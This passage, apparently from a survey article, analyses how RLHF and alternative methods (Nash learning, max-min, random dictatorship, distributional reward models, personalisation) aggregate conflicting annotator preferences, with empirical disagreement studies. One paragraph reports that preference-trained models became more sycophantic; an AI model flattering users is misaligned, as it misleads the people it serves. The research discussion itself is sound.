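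Munos and colleagues use a cycle of preferences to argue that their method reflects diversity better than RLHF. In their example, one type of person prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z and a third prefers Z to X, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, Nash learning produces X and Y 34% of the time each and Z 32% of the time, while RLHF without a penalty produces only Y. If the shares become 34%, 33% and 33%, the output of Nash learning barely changes, but RLHF switches entirely to X. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports a simulation in which RLHF likewise settled on one arbitrary colour. But Nash learning changes this gradually only when there is a cycle. With just two options, it also switches completely when the majority crosses 50%.

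A KL penalty softens these results and makes them depend on the reference policy again. If the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 is about 55% A, 41% B and 4% C. At β = 1 it is 35% A, 38% B and 27% C. B leads at β = 1 because the strong penalty keeps C common, and B does well against C.

*Jackpot!* also cites a 2020 proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms. The proof's importance depends on whether one accepts Arrow's requirement that the ranking of two options not depend on any others, which Maskin considered too strict.

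Another argument for Nash learning is that it has the best possible worst-case average utility. The proof in *Distortion of AI Alignment* is short. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness η, the chance that someone prefers x to y is at most

½ + η · (¼ · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½) / η.

This bound is linear, so it also holds for average utilities and average win rates. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every alternative, including the policy with the highest average utility. So ¼ times the equilibrium policy's average utility must be at least ℓ times the highest average utility. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), or about 2.3 when η = 4.6, which matches the lower bound for any method that gets one comparison per person. Unlike RLHF's guarantee, this one holds for any KL limit, reference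 policy and way of choosing pairs.

The guarantee depends on people choosing less consistently when they care less. The annotators in the running example always choose the option they prefer, which corresponds to an infinite η, so the bound is useless there. In Profile I, Nash learning picks A and gets 58% of the highest average utility. If the same people chose with η = 4.6, the 55 would choose A over B only 61% of the time, B would win 66% of the pooled votes, and Nash learning would pick B.

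### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model r_g to each group g of annotators and choose the policy that maximises

min over g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

They call this egalitarian, since only the group with the lowest expected reward counts at any point in training. If the two camps in Profile I are the groups and there is no KL penalty, A gives the worse-off camp 0, B gives it 0.9 and C gives it 0.8, so among single responses the method picks B. A policy can do slightly better by randomising, since writing A 9% of the time and B 91% gives both camps about 0.91.

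In Profile II, the best policy for the worse-off camp writes A 18% of the time and B otherwise, which gives everyone 0.264. Always writing A would give an average of 0.595. The majority gives up most of what it wants so the minority can gain a little, which is the standard objection to max-min rules.

As Shirali and colleagues noted, adding a constant to someone's utilities can change the max-min choice without changing any of that person's comparisons. For example, adding 2 to all the utilities of the 45 in Profile I would make the 55 the worse-off group under every response, and max-min would pick A. The max-min choice in the Pell Grant example also depends on where each group's utilities start. If leaving the paragraph out is worth 0 to everyone, including it makes the high-income customers the worst-off group, at −0.05, so max-min leaves it out. Max-min protects low-income students only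 if someone first decides that they start from a lower level of utility.

Someone must also define the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues fix the number of groups in advance, then alternate between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels and refitting each model to its members' labels. This requires knowing which labels came from the same person. A small group also gets no protection if the algorithm merges it with a larger one. If the algorithm sorted the chatbot's customers by whether they like long answers, low-income students could end up in both groups and be a minority in each.

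The early experiments are favourable. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and trained Tulu2-7B, an open-weight model. With ten majority annotators for every minority one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. For the same two groups, the max-min policy's answers were judged better than those of the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. Policies from a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively.

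The majority lost nothing here, which suggests that the two groups' wishes did not directly conflict. Nor did they in a smaller test, in which 80% of simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, since a review can be both. The main test also used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of groups in advance.

### Random dictatorship

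A random dictatorship draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite response. In the running example, it writes A 55% of the time and B 45%. It never writes C, because nobody ranks C first, whereas preference matching gave C about 12% of the time.

Anonymous comparisons are enough to run this method in this case. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so its share of first places can't exceed its lowest win rate. Those limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0 for C. They add up to exactly 100%, so each share must equal its limit. In general the limits add up to more, and the shares remain uncertain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also argues for making a policy's output proportional to the population.

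The rule gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, but people who would have accepted a compromise lose out. In Profile I, B is nearly as good as A for the 55 and far better for the 45, yet the lottery still picks A more than half the time. It gets 77% of the highest average utility there and 69% in Profile II. The lottery is a reasonable hedge for a developer who doesn't know which profile is true, since always picking A risks getting 58% and always picking B risks getting 32%.

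### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a response to their own Borda theorem. In place of one score, the model gives each response a range of possible utilities. One version gives response a a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and predicts

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

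where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of utility levels. The spread is meant to capture disagreement and other hidden context, so more data won't necessarily shrink it.

The normal version can fit all three votes in the running example almost exactly, which a single score cannot do. One fit gives B a mean of 0 and C a mean of −0.01, both with tiny spreads, and gives A a mean of 0.126 and a standard deviation of 1. B then beats C practically every time, and A beats each of them about 55% of the time. Ranking by the mean puts A first. But a developer who wants to avoid contested responses can rank by a low percentile, which puts B first. The 1st percentile, for example, is about −2.2 for A and close to 0 for B.

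Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Model trained on the mixed data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
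|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from ranking by a low percentile, since ranking by the mean was worse than the standard method. The models could also detect the conflict without being given any information about it. In the normal version, the text explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the mixture. This is an early result about reward models. The researchers did not train a chatbot on them, and the data deliberately combined two conflicting objectives.

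Avoiding contested responses is itself a normative commitment. It suits jailbreaks, where one of the competing concerns is safety, but it would penalize a joke that half the audience loves, or a paragraph about the Pell Grant that most customers would rather skip.

Which response counts as contested can also depend on the pool. In the running example, A has the large spread because B and C stay together while A moves from above them to below them. If the pool contained a clumsy version of A instead of C, B would have the large spread, and the 1st percentile would favour A. With only A and B in the pool, the votes can't show which is contested.

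### Several reward models, or one for each person

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a weighted set of reward models to preserve disagreement among annotators. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the running example, a model that ranks A over B over C with weight 0.55 and one that ranks B over C over A with weight 0.45 reproduce the vote shares for every pair.

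A small set of reward models can be enough for a large population. If developers could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the mean squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so with 25 annotators the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. But developers can't observe anyone's full preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated set from the vote shares is computationally intractable in general. Halpern and colleagues therefore add reward models one at a time and train each on the remaining error. Their sets were better calibrated than the best possible single ranking. A single ranking is easy to beat, though, because it in effect predicts a unanimous vote on every pair, which is off by 45 points when the vote splits 55–45.

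The method doesn't need a record of who gave which label, but without one it can produce viewpoints that nobody holds. Suppose half of a population ranks X over Z over Y, and the other half has the reverse ranking, Y over Z over X. The population then splits evenly on every pair. A set of two models, one ranking X over Y over Z and the other the reverse, also splits evenly on every pair. That set is perfectly calibrated, but neither model ranks Y first, although half the people do.

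Developers may also want to remove extreme viewpoints. Halpern and colleagues define a viewpoint as extreme if it disagrees with annotators far more often than the best single ranking does, and they prove that removing such viewpoints loses little calibration. In a perfectly calibrated set, viewpoints with more than eleven times the lowest achievable rate of disagreement make up at most a tenth of the weight. But if only five of the 100 annotators wanted the long answer, their ranking would disagree with a random annotator 19 times as often as the majority's would, and a filter with that cutoff would delete it whether the view was dangerous or just unusual.

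After training a policy for each reward model, developers have to decide how to use the policies. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or a summary of them, choosing the policy that best fits a user's stated preference, or sampling a policy according to its weight. Sampling gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, as a random dictatorship does. Matching the policy to each user's stated preference gives everyone their favourite. The reward models are the same in each case, so the deployment decision settles the conflict.

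Personalisation goes further by estimating a reward function for each user. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, few users provide enough data for a separate model, so these methods describe each person as a mixture of common components. Such a mixture is likely to fit people with unusual preferences worst. Both papers also warn that fitting answers closely to each user could reinforce their existing views. This is one reason the 2025 paper gives for keeping the set of reward models small.

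Personalisation is hard to improve on for answer length, because giving one person a short answer doesn't stop anyone else from getting a long one. It doesn't help when one decision affects many people. If two patients need the same kidney, giving each user a different recommendation doesn't settle who receives it.

### Incentives to misreport

Any method that responds to people's preferences may give them a reason to exaggerate. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever others do. They show that neither max-min training nor maximising average utility is strategyproof. In Profile I, the max-min policy gives the 55 a utility of 0.909. If they claimed that B and C were worth nothing to them, the policy would split evenly between A and B, and their true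 utility would rise to 0.95. Annotators who only make comparisons can exaggerate similarly by always choosing the response they mildly prefer when they would otherwise waver.

A single strategic annotator can do great damage in the worst case. In the paper's example, one annotator disagrees strongly with the rest and claims to care about a feature that matters to nobody. That claim then determines which policy maximises average reported utility, and the policy's true average utility falls almost to zero.

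Making a method strategyproof, so that annotators can't gain by misreporting their preferences, can also lower average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can end up with only 1/k of the highest average utility. They rely on a classic theorem in voting theory, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can produce terrible outcomes for most people.

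Their alternative estimates each annotator's feature weights separately and takes the median for each feature, with a cautious adjustment for uncertainty. An extreme report can't move a median far. Under restrictive assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as each person labels more pairs, and the policy approaches the highest average utility as the numbers of people and labels grow. Outside those assumptions, the median may not reflect strong preferences. In Profile I, 55 of the 100 annotators put a negative weight on length, so the median is negative and the method picks A, although B has a much higher average utility.

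### Choosing the consequences directly

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare several of these rules in one framework. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, with weights θ_n for person n. If α is the difference in features between the two options and p is the probability that the model picks the first, the model's impact is

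ψ = E[α · (p − ½)],

averaged over the decisions it will face. Person n's welfare, compared with tossing a coin each time, is then just θ_n · ψ. One vector therefore records everything about the model that matters to anyone's welfare.

The main theorem shows that, with finitely many kinds of decision, the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and exactly one setting of the model's relevant parameters produces each impact in the shape's interior. Developers can therefore choose the consequences they want and work back to the model. Maximising average welfare, which is complicated in terms of the parameters, is a linear problem in terms of impacts.

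A simple case shows why considering decisions together helps. Half the time, the model chooses between A and B, with the utilities in Profile I. The rest of the time, it chooses whether to include a worked example, which is worth 1 to the 55 and −0.1 to the 45.

| Rule | Welfare of each of the 55 | Welfare of each of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority on both | 0.275 | −0.275 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.0275 | −0.0275 |
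| Write B and include the example | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Under the last rule, each group gives up the decision that matters less to it. It also has the highest average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that settling each decision by a separate vote is strategyproof if extra support for an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen. Random dictatorship is one such rule, and a single model can reproduce its welfare effects exactly or as closely as developers like. This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorem, because random dictatorship can still lose almost all the achievable welfare, and in the table it gets about 1% of the highest average. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

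They also show that standard reward fitting has the same effect as drawing a random annotator for each decision and following that person's choice. If annotators choose consistently, nobody gains by lying. This result covers a model that picks between two options with the fitted probabilities. In the Borda example, 36 of the 55 could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. With such a model, that lie would only make it choose C over B more often, which the liars don't want. The lie works in the Borda example because policy training with a small β favours the response with the highest score, and the lie changes which response that is.

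Developers can add guarantees to the objective, such as a harm floor, which requires that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen level. The best policy then maximises a weighted average in which people at the floor get extra weight. Another option lets a policy harm someone only in proportion to the benefit to society. Max-min protection is a special case of this approach.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rules on real choices about who should receive a kidney, where to send donated food, which language-model response is better and whom a vehicle should spare in trolley problems. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices. The table shows how far average welfare under random dictatorship fell below the highest possible, and the average majority margin, which is larger when people agree more. The last column shows how often the estimated weights predicted choices left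 out of the fitting.

| Decisions | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The paper describes these losses as limited, and they are far from the worst case, but 42% is a lot to lose in exchange for honest reporting. Standard reward fitting loses the same amount if people choose consistently, each person has equal weight in the labels, and nobody sharpens the result.

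The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators. Maximising average welfare, standard fitting and random dictatorship all left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. Harm floors prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, because they accommodated a small number of people. When choices were nearly deterministic, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly.

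The results depend on the estimated utilities. For trolley problems, the predictions had an average logistic loss of 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%, so some of the apparent disagreement may be estimation error. The food data came from only 19 people. Ignoring curvature in the utilities lost at most 4% of welfare. People who choose more consistently also count for more, whatever they have at stake, as with other methods that infer intensity from noisy choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that developers know which decisions the model will face and have features that capture what people care about.

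The table applies the replacements to the running example, without a KL penalty. The harm floor treats the choice between A and B as the only decision, so any policy other than a coin toss leaves one camp worse off than a coin toss would.

| Method | Result | What it favours | Who can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | A | Head-to-head majorities | Minorities, even large ones |
| Max-min (Profile I) | 91% B, 9% A | The group with the lowest utility | Larger groups with more at stake |
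| Random dictatorship | 55% A, 45% B | An equal chance for each person | People who would accept a compromise |
| Distributional learning, 1st percentile | B | Uncontested responses | People whose favourite divides opinion |
| Calibrated set of reward models | Depends on deployment | Vote shares | Groups filtered out as extreme |
| Personalisation | A for the 55, B for the 45 | The person asking | Others whom the answer affects |
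| Median of feature weights | A | The middle annotator | Minorities with strong preferences |
| Harm floor at zero | 50% A, 50% B | Avoiding losses | People with a lot to gain |

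## How large are these effects in real data and trained models?

The theorems describe what a method does with a given pattern of disagreement, usually assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. How much they matter in practice depends first on how often people disagree about chatbot answers.

### How often do people disagree?

Most public preference datasets can't show how two people would judge the same pair of responses, because only one person judged each pair. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. But each participant wrote their own prompts, so this dataset has the same limitation.

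When several people judge each pair, the disagreement rate depends heavily on how disagreement is defined. The rates given earlier, from Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences*, were 39% for MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and 24% for HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). They fall to 11% and 15% if only pairs with strong preferences on both sides count. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports disagreement in 85% of cases. About three people rated each of its 1,761 responses on five-point scales, and any difference counted as disagreement, even between "agree" and "strongly agree".

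These rates also don't show how evenly people split. With four annotators and no ties, a rate of 39% would arise if every pair split people 88–12, or if 45% of pairs split them 55–45, like A and B in the running example, and the rest were unanimous. Borda and majority rule would almost always pick the same winner in the first case but could often differ in the second. Two-against-two splits would be more than twice as common in the second case, so anyone with the individual labels can tell the two apart.

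People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it only slightly better. The remaining cases were not all reversals, because people could also call the answers about the same. The difference supports an assumption behind several methods described earlier, that people choose more consistently when they care more.

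Two people with identical tastes who err independently will agree with each other only as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices, so self-consistency is a benchmark for agreement between people. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, almost the same as the 74% self-consistency here. This shows that people can disagree about a quarter of the time without having different values, but the tasks were different and ten people is a tiny sample, so we can't conclude that the InstructGPT annotators all wanted the same thing.

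*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on a larger scale, bringing back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each participant talked to four models, rated them from 0 to 100 and ranked them. The ratings and the ranking put the same model first in only 69% of trials, although participants gave both in the same session. Yet 92% agreed that a statement they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Endorsing one's own words is an easy test, but the two results are compatible, because someone can have a settled idea of what they want from a chatbot and still choose erratically between two decent answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that qualified evaluators made inconsistent and sometimes circular choices, particularly when the comparison was hard.

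People's preferences do differ widely when researchers offer them clearly different answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants each saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to express opposite values or a balance between them. For example, a grieving person might want a reply that draws on their faith or a secular one. Preferences centred on the balanced responses, but substantial numbers of people in every country leaned towards each combination of values.

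The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and towards individual self-expression over security, a profile shared by only 41% of participants. These were finished models, so their pretraining text, example answers, annotators and written guidelines could all have contributed to the mismatch, as well as the algorithm.

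### Do reward models notice?

In theory, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to every label gives two evenly matched responses nearly equal scores, but a real reward model has to predict from the text how annotators will split. *Diverging Preferences* tested this with models trained on Llama-3-8B. One learned to predict pooled helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

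Training on each annotator's label separately made the gaps smaller overall, but the models still treated contested pairs much like agreed ones. Keeping the dissenting labels in the dataset therefore doesn't ensure the reward model learns where people disagree. Policy training with a small β can then turn a gap that the votes didn't justify into a near-certain preference.

### Does pooling people's preferences cost them much?

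The best evidence on trained models comes from experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Park's comparison of Llama before and after post-training, described earlier, changed everything at once. Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating aggregation by training two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same PRISM ratings. One used standard DPO on everyone's pooled preferences, while the other also learned a short numerical code for each person. In a blind test, participants then compared both with the starting model and with a model whose prompt described the participant.

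| Model | Chosen as best first response | Average rating compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Starting model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompt describing the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from preference training itself. Personalising added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and after a full conversation the difference in how often people ranked each model first was not statistically significant. This is evidence that pooling does not usually leave people much worse off.

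It is weaker evidence that pooling is harmless. The median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, so the personal codes may have captured little of how people differed. Participants also chose their own topics. As Kirk and colleagues point out, a pooled model can therefore learn what people who ask about prayer tend to like, which is already a form of personalisation. An average over 530 people also gives little information about those with unusual preferences.

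The comparison with the starting model mixes the effects of DPO, the PRISM participants and the instructions they followed. It shows that training shifted behaviour towards what people reward. The trained models wrote longer answers, and an AI grader scored them as more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. An extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied its odds of being someone's favourite by about 1.6. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage, but the personalised model kept a significant one.

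### Who labels, and how developers combine the labels

Ali and colleagues varied the annotators and the aggregation rule in separate experiments, using seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic output than training on men's (by 0.035 on the study's scale). Output was more emotionally aware after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives' (by 0.049), and after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants' (by 0.046). Because the method was the same each time, these differences come from who supplied the ratings, not from the algorithm. The differences are small, and people within each group also disagreed a good deal.

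Next they kept the participants and the training method and changed how they handled disagreement:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The 53% figure quoted earlier, which compares keeping every rating with taking the majority, may partly reflect the amount of data. Participants gave 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, whereas a majority vote leaves at most one rating per response. Comparing majority voting with averaging is fairer, since averaging also leaves one rating per response, and averaging reduced toxicity 45% more. The poor result for unanimous ratings is less informative, because only about 15% of responses had them.

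Switching from majority ratings to average ratings changed toxicity scores twice as much as switching from men's ratings to women's. This is the clearest evidence that how ratings are combined can matter as much as who provides them. But GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity, the prompts all concerned gender, and nobody asked the outvoted participants whether they preferred the resulting models.

### Same preferences, different algorithm

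*Value Drifts* found that preference training on two popular datasets barely changed models' stances. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets mostly took similar positions and differed in style, so the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. They then used these pairs to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each of three algorithms.

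When the labels always favoured the supportive response, DPO raised the model's average probability of supporting immigration by 53 percentage points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO, the reinforcement-learning method in the classic pipeline, left it unchanged. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, since the starting model rarely took that position.

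This separates the effect of the training method from that of the annotators better than most studies do, but each method used its own settings. A smaller β let PPO move further, as theory predicts. The researchers report the opposite for DPO, which is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimal policy and suggests that training stopped well short of the optimum. The ranking of the algorithms also depends on the data. On UltraFeedback, one of the two popular datasets, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and PPO by 20, while DPO raised it by only 1. The first two shifts are rather large, given that the paper summarises the result as minimal change. Every label in the synthetic data pointed the same way, so that experiment measures how far each algorithm follows a unanimous preference, not how it resolves conflicting ones.

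Zhang, Milli and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and varied the candidate responses. When they sampled four answers independently from one model, the set included an answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. They then had GPT-4o label the responses according to one chosen value and fine-tuned models on the labels. Models trained on the independently sampled answers expressed that value hardly more than the original model did. Models trained on the diverse answers beat the original on that value about 70–90% of the time. The labelling rule was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the response pool. If the pool gives people no way to express a preference, that preference can't influence the model under any voting rule.

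A test of much larger models suggests that preference training may have less influence on some behaviour than its prominence implies. In 2026 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the production models, which had further training, on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating. The team warns that this may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini. The tests don't measure whose tastes or opinions a model reflects.

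Supervised fine-tuning can, however, pass on the effects of another model's preference training. WildChat, one of the datasets in *Value Drifts*, consists of conversations with GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on it made a Llama model's answers about immigration much more neutral, in line with GPT-3.5's cautious style. A developer who uses another model's answers as examples may adopt the way that model's makers settled disagreements, even without fitting a reward model.

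### What current training keeps

The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book still treats preference training as a core stage that developers can't easily drop. It covers reward models, KL penalties and DPO at length, along with checkable rewards, AI feedback, written constitutions and rubrics. Lambert notes that large companies often keep their newest methods hidden, so readers can learn more from public sources about which tools exist than about the β or pooling rule behind any particular commercial model.

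Checkable rewards remove one source of conflict, but whoever writes the checking program still decides what it checks. A test that checks only the final number in a solution does not reward explanations that students can follow, so the model's earlier training largely determines how much it explains.

With AI feedback, a model replaces the human annotator, as in UltraFeedback. The model often follows a written text, as in constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the original version, a model compared two responses under a principle drawn at random from a list, and the developers trained a preference model on these comparisons and on human judgments of helpfulness.

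If the fitted model isn't given the principle the judge used, the Borda theorem applies here too, with principles in place of people. Suppose a list contains three differently worded principles about avoiding harm and one about candour, each equally likely to be used. Avoiding harm then gets three times the weight of candour, even though that weighting isn't written anywhere in the text.

| Choice | What happens when an AI labels responses under a written text |
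|---|---|
| Whose values count | Moves to the authors of the text |
| Priority between conflicting aims | Moves to the text, or to the judge where the text is vague |
| Turning labels into scores | Stays the same if developers fit a Bradley–Terry model |
| Which responses to compare | Still a choice for developers |
| Reference policy and β | Still a choice for developers |

Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution already combines people's views about principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. If 55 members of a drafting committee want short answers and 45 want long ones, they have to settle the disagreement before training begins. They can at least discuss it and publish the result. If they compromise on "answer at an appropriate length", they leave the decision to the judge model.

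Rubrics, which Lambert describes as AI feedback specific to each prompt, can change the aggregation rule. Suppose a rubric for a question about paying for college gives three points for mentioning the Pell Grant and one for brevity. If training uses the total directly as the reward, there are no pairwise votes and no Borda count. The grant's importance to low-income students becomes an explicit number, but the rubric's author, rather than the students, estimates it.

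An AI judge could instead imitate many different people. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and the transcripts of their four conversations. Its overall ranking of the models correlated almost perfectly with the human one, though it swapped the top two. It picked an individual's favourite only 40% of the time, where chance would give 25% and people were consistent with their own ratings 69% of the time. When the simulated users held their own conversations, accuracy fell to 32%. The simulated users also varied much less than real ones. Simulated annotators may therefore estimate average preferences adequately but lose most of the disagreement that an aggregation rule has to settle.

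### The missing experiment

The most useful missing evidence would come from an experiment that changes only the aggregation rule and has the annotators compare the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would use the same starting model, responses, annotators, amount of data and β throughout. One model would train on majority labels, another on every label, and others on alternatives such as a max-min objective. Ali and colleagues varied the rule but measured toxicity, while Kirk and colleagues asked the original participants but compared pooling only with personalisation. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the welfare effects of several rules from real choices, but did not train a language model under each one.

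Suitable data now exist in the Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses in the dataset. It also records who gave each label, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. If some annotators judged the same pairs twice, researchers could also separate stable differences from noise.

The experiment would need careful controls, because the effects could be small. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) changed only the text of the example answers and trained three models on each version. Models trained on answers rewritten for style answered ambiguous social questions 0.8 percentage points more often than the starting model, while models trained on the original answers did so 1.5 points less often. The rewriting therefore made a difference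 of 2.3 points, and Han would have seen only about a third of it without the second group.

Average satisfaction would also be the wrong main outcome to measure. Suppose a new rule changes the answer to 4% of prompts, each time replacing an answer that 45% of people prefer with one that 55% prefer. The share of people who get their preferred answer rises by 10 points on those prompts but by only 0.4 points overall, which a study the size of PRISM-X would probably miss. If the 45% are the same people every time, they lose on every prompt where the rule makes a difference. To detect that, researchers would have to report each annotator's results on the prompts where annotators disagreed.

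## Are these ethical commitments or modelling errors?

A statistician could accept every theorem so far and still deny that any of them is about ethics. On this view, a reward model that ranks responses by Borda score has fitted its data badly and needs a better model. Others see the same result as a hidden value judgment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When people disagree, a training method ranks responses in the same order as some voting rule R.
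2. R favours some of these people over others.
3. The developers could have used a method that follows a different rule.
4. So developers who use the method are taking a side.

### Does the argument work?

The match with a voting rule is exact for reward models in which each score can vary independently, but only approximate for real ones. It also applies only to the scores, whereas a chatbot's responses depend on the reference policy and β as well. The match therefore does not establish that a chatbot trained with RLHF follows the Borda rule.

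A voting rule favours some annotators only relative to another rule. Borda, for example, favours the 45 annotators who want the long answer compared with Copeland, which puts the short answer first. When annotators agree, or when their votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, both rules give the same order and nobody gains from the choice between them. Even when the orders differ, the annotators who lose out may change from one prompt to the next, so everyone does about equally well over time.

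The claim that developers had an alternative is the weakest, at least historically. OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in 2022, the year before researchers connected RLHF with Borda. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one annotator, and with a single label per pair, the Borda and Copeland rankings for a prompt are the same. The developers would have had to pay for more labels before they could choose between the two.

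The alternatives are now better understood. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions that approximate voting rules, including Copeland, so choosing a loss amounts to choosing a rule. It adds that the objectives with the most attractive properties are often the hardest to optimise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that some links between newer training methods and explicit aggregation rules rest on preprints and aren't yet settled practice.

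The conclusion holds in a modest sense. A committee that decides everything by a show of hands uses majority rule even if nobody proposed it. Whether its members deserve blame depends on what they knew, but the minority loses just as much either way.

The developers don't necessarily hold the moral theory that would justify the rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophers' distinction between a decision procedure and a standard of rightness. A utilitarian might use Borda because it tracks average utility well when people's utilities are evenly spaced. Someone who values compromise might use it because it picks broadly acceptable responses. Both settle the conflict between the 55 and the 45 in the same way, so using the method commits them to an answer about who gets their way, but not to a particular justification for it.

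### Is Borda just a mistake?

Researchers usually describe reward learning as estimating hidden utilities from noisy comparisons. Halpern and colleagues argue that this description makes reconciling conflicting judgments look like a technical detail, when it is a choice of aggregation rule. An obvious reply is that nobody chose the Borda count. On this view, its results differ from those of other rules only when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, so the effect is misspecification, which statisticians know how to handle.

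The fitted model in the running example is misspecified, and its predictions are off by about 18 percentage points in every contest. But correcting an error requires a target. If the target is to predict the votes, the distributional model described earlier fits all three contests almost exactly. The developer still has to choose whether to rank by the mean or by a low percentile, and that choice can change which answer comes first. If the target is average utility, comparison data often can't identify it.

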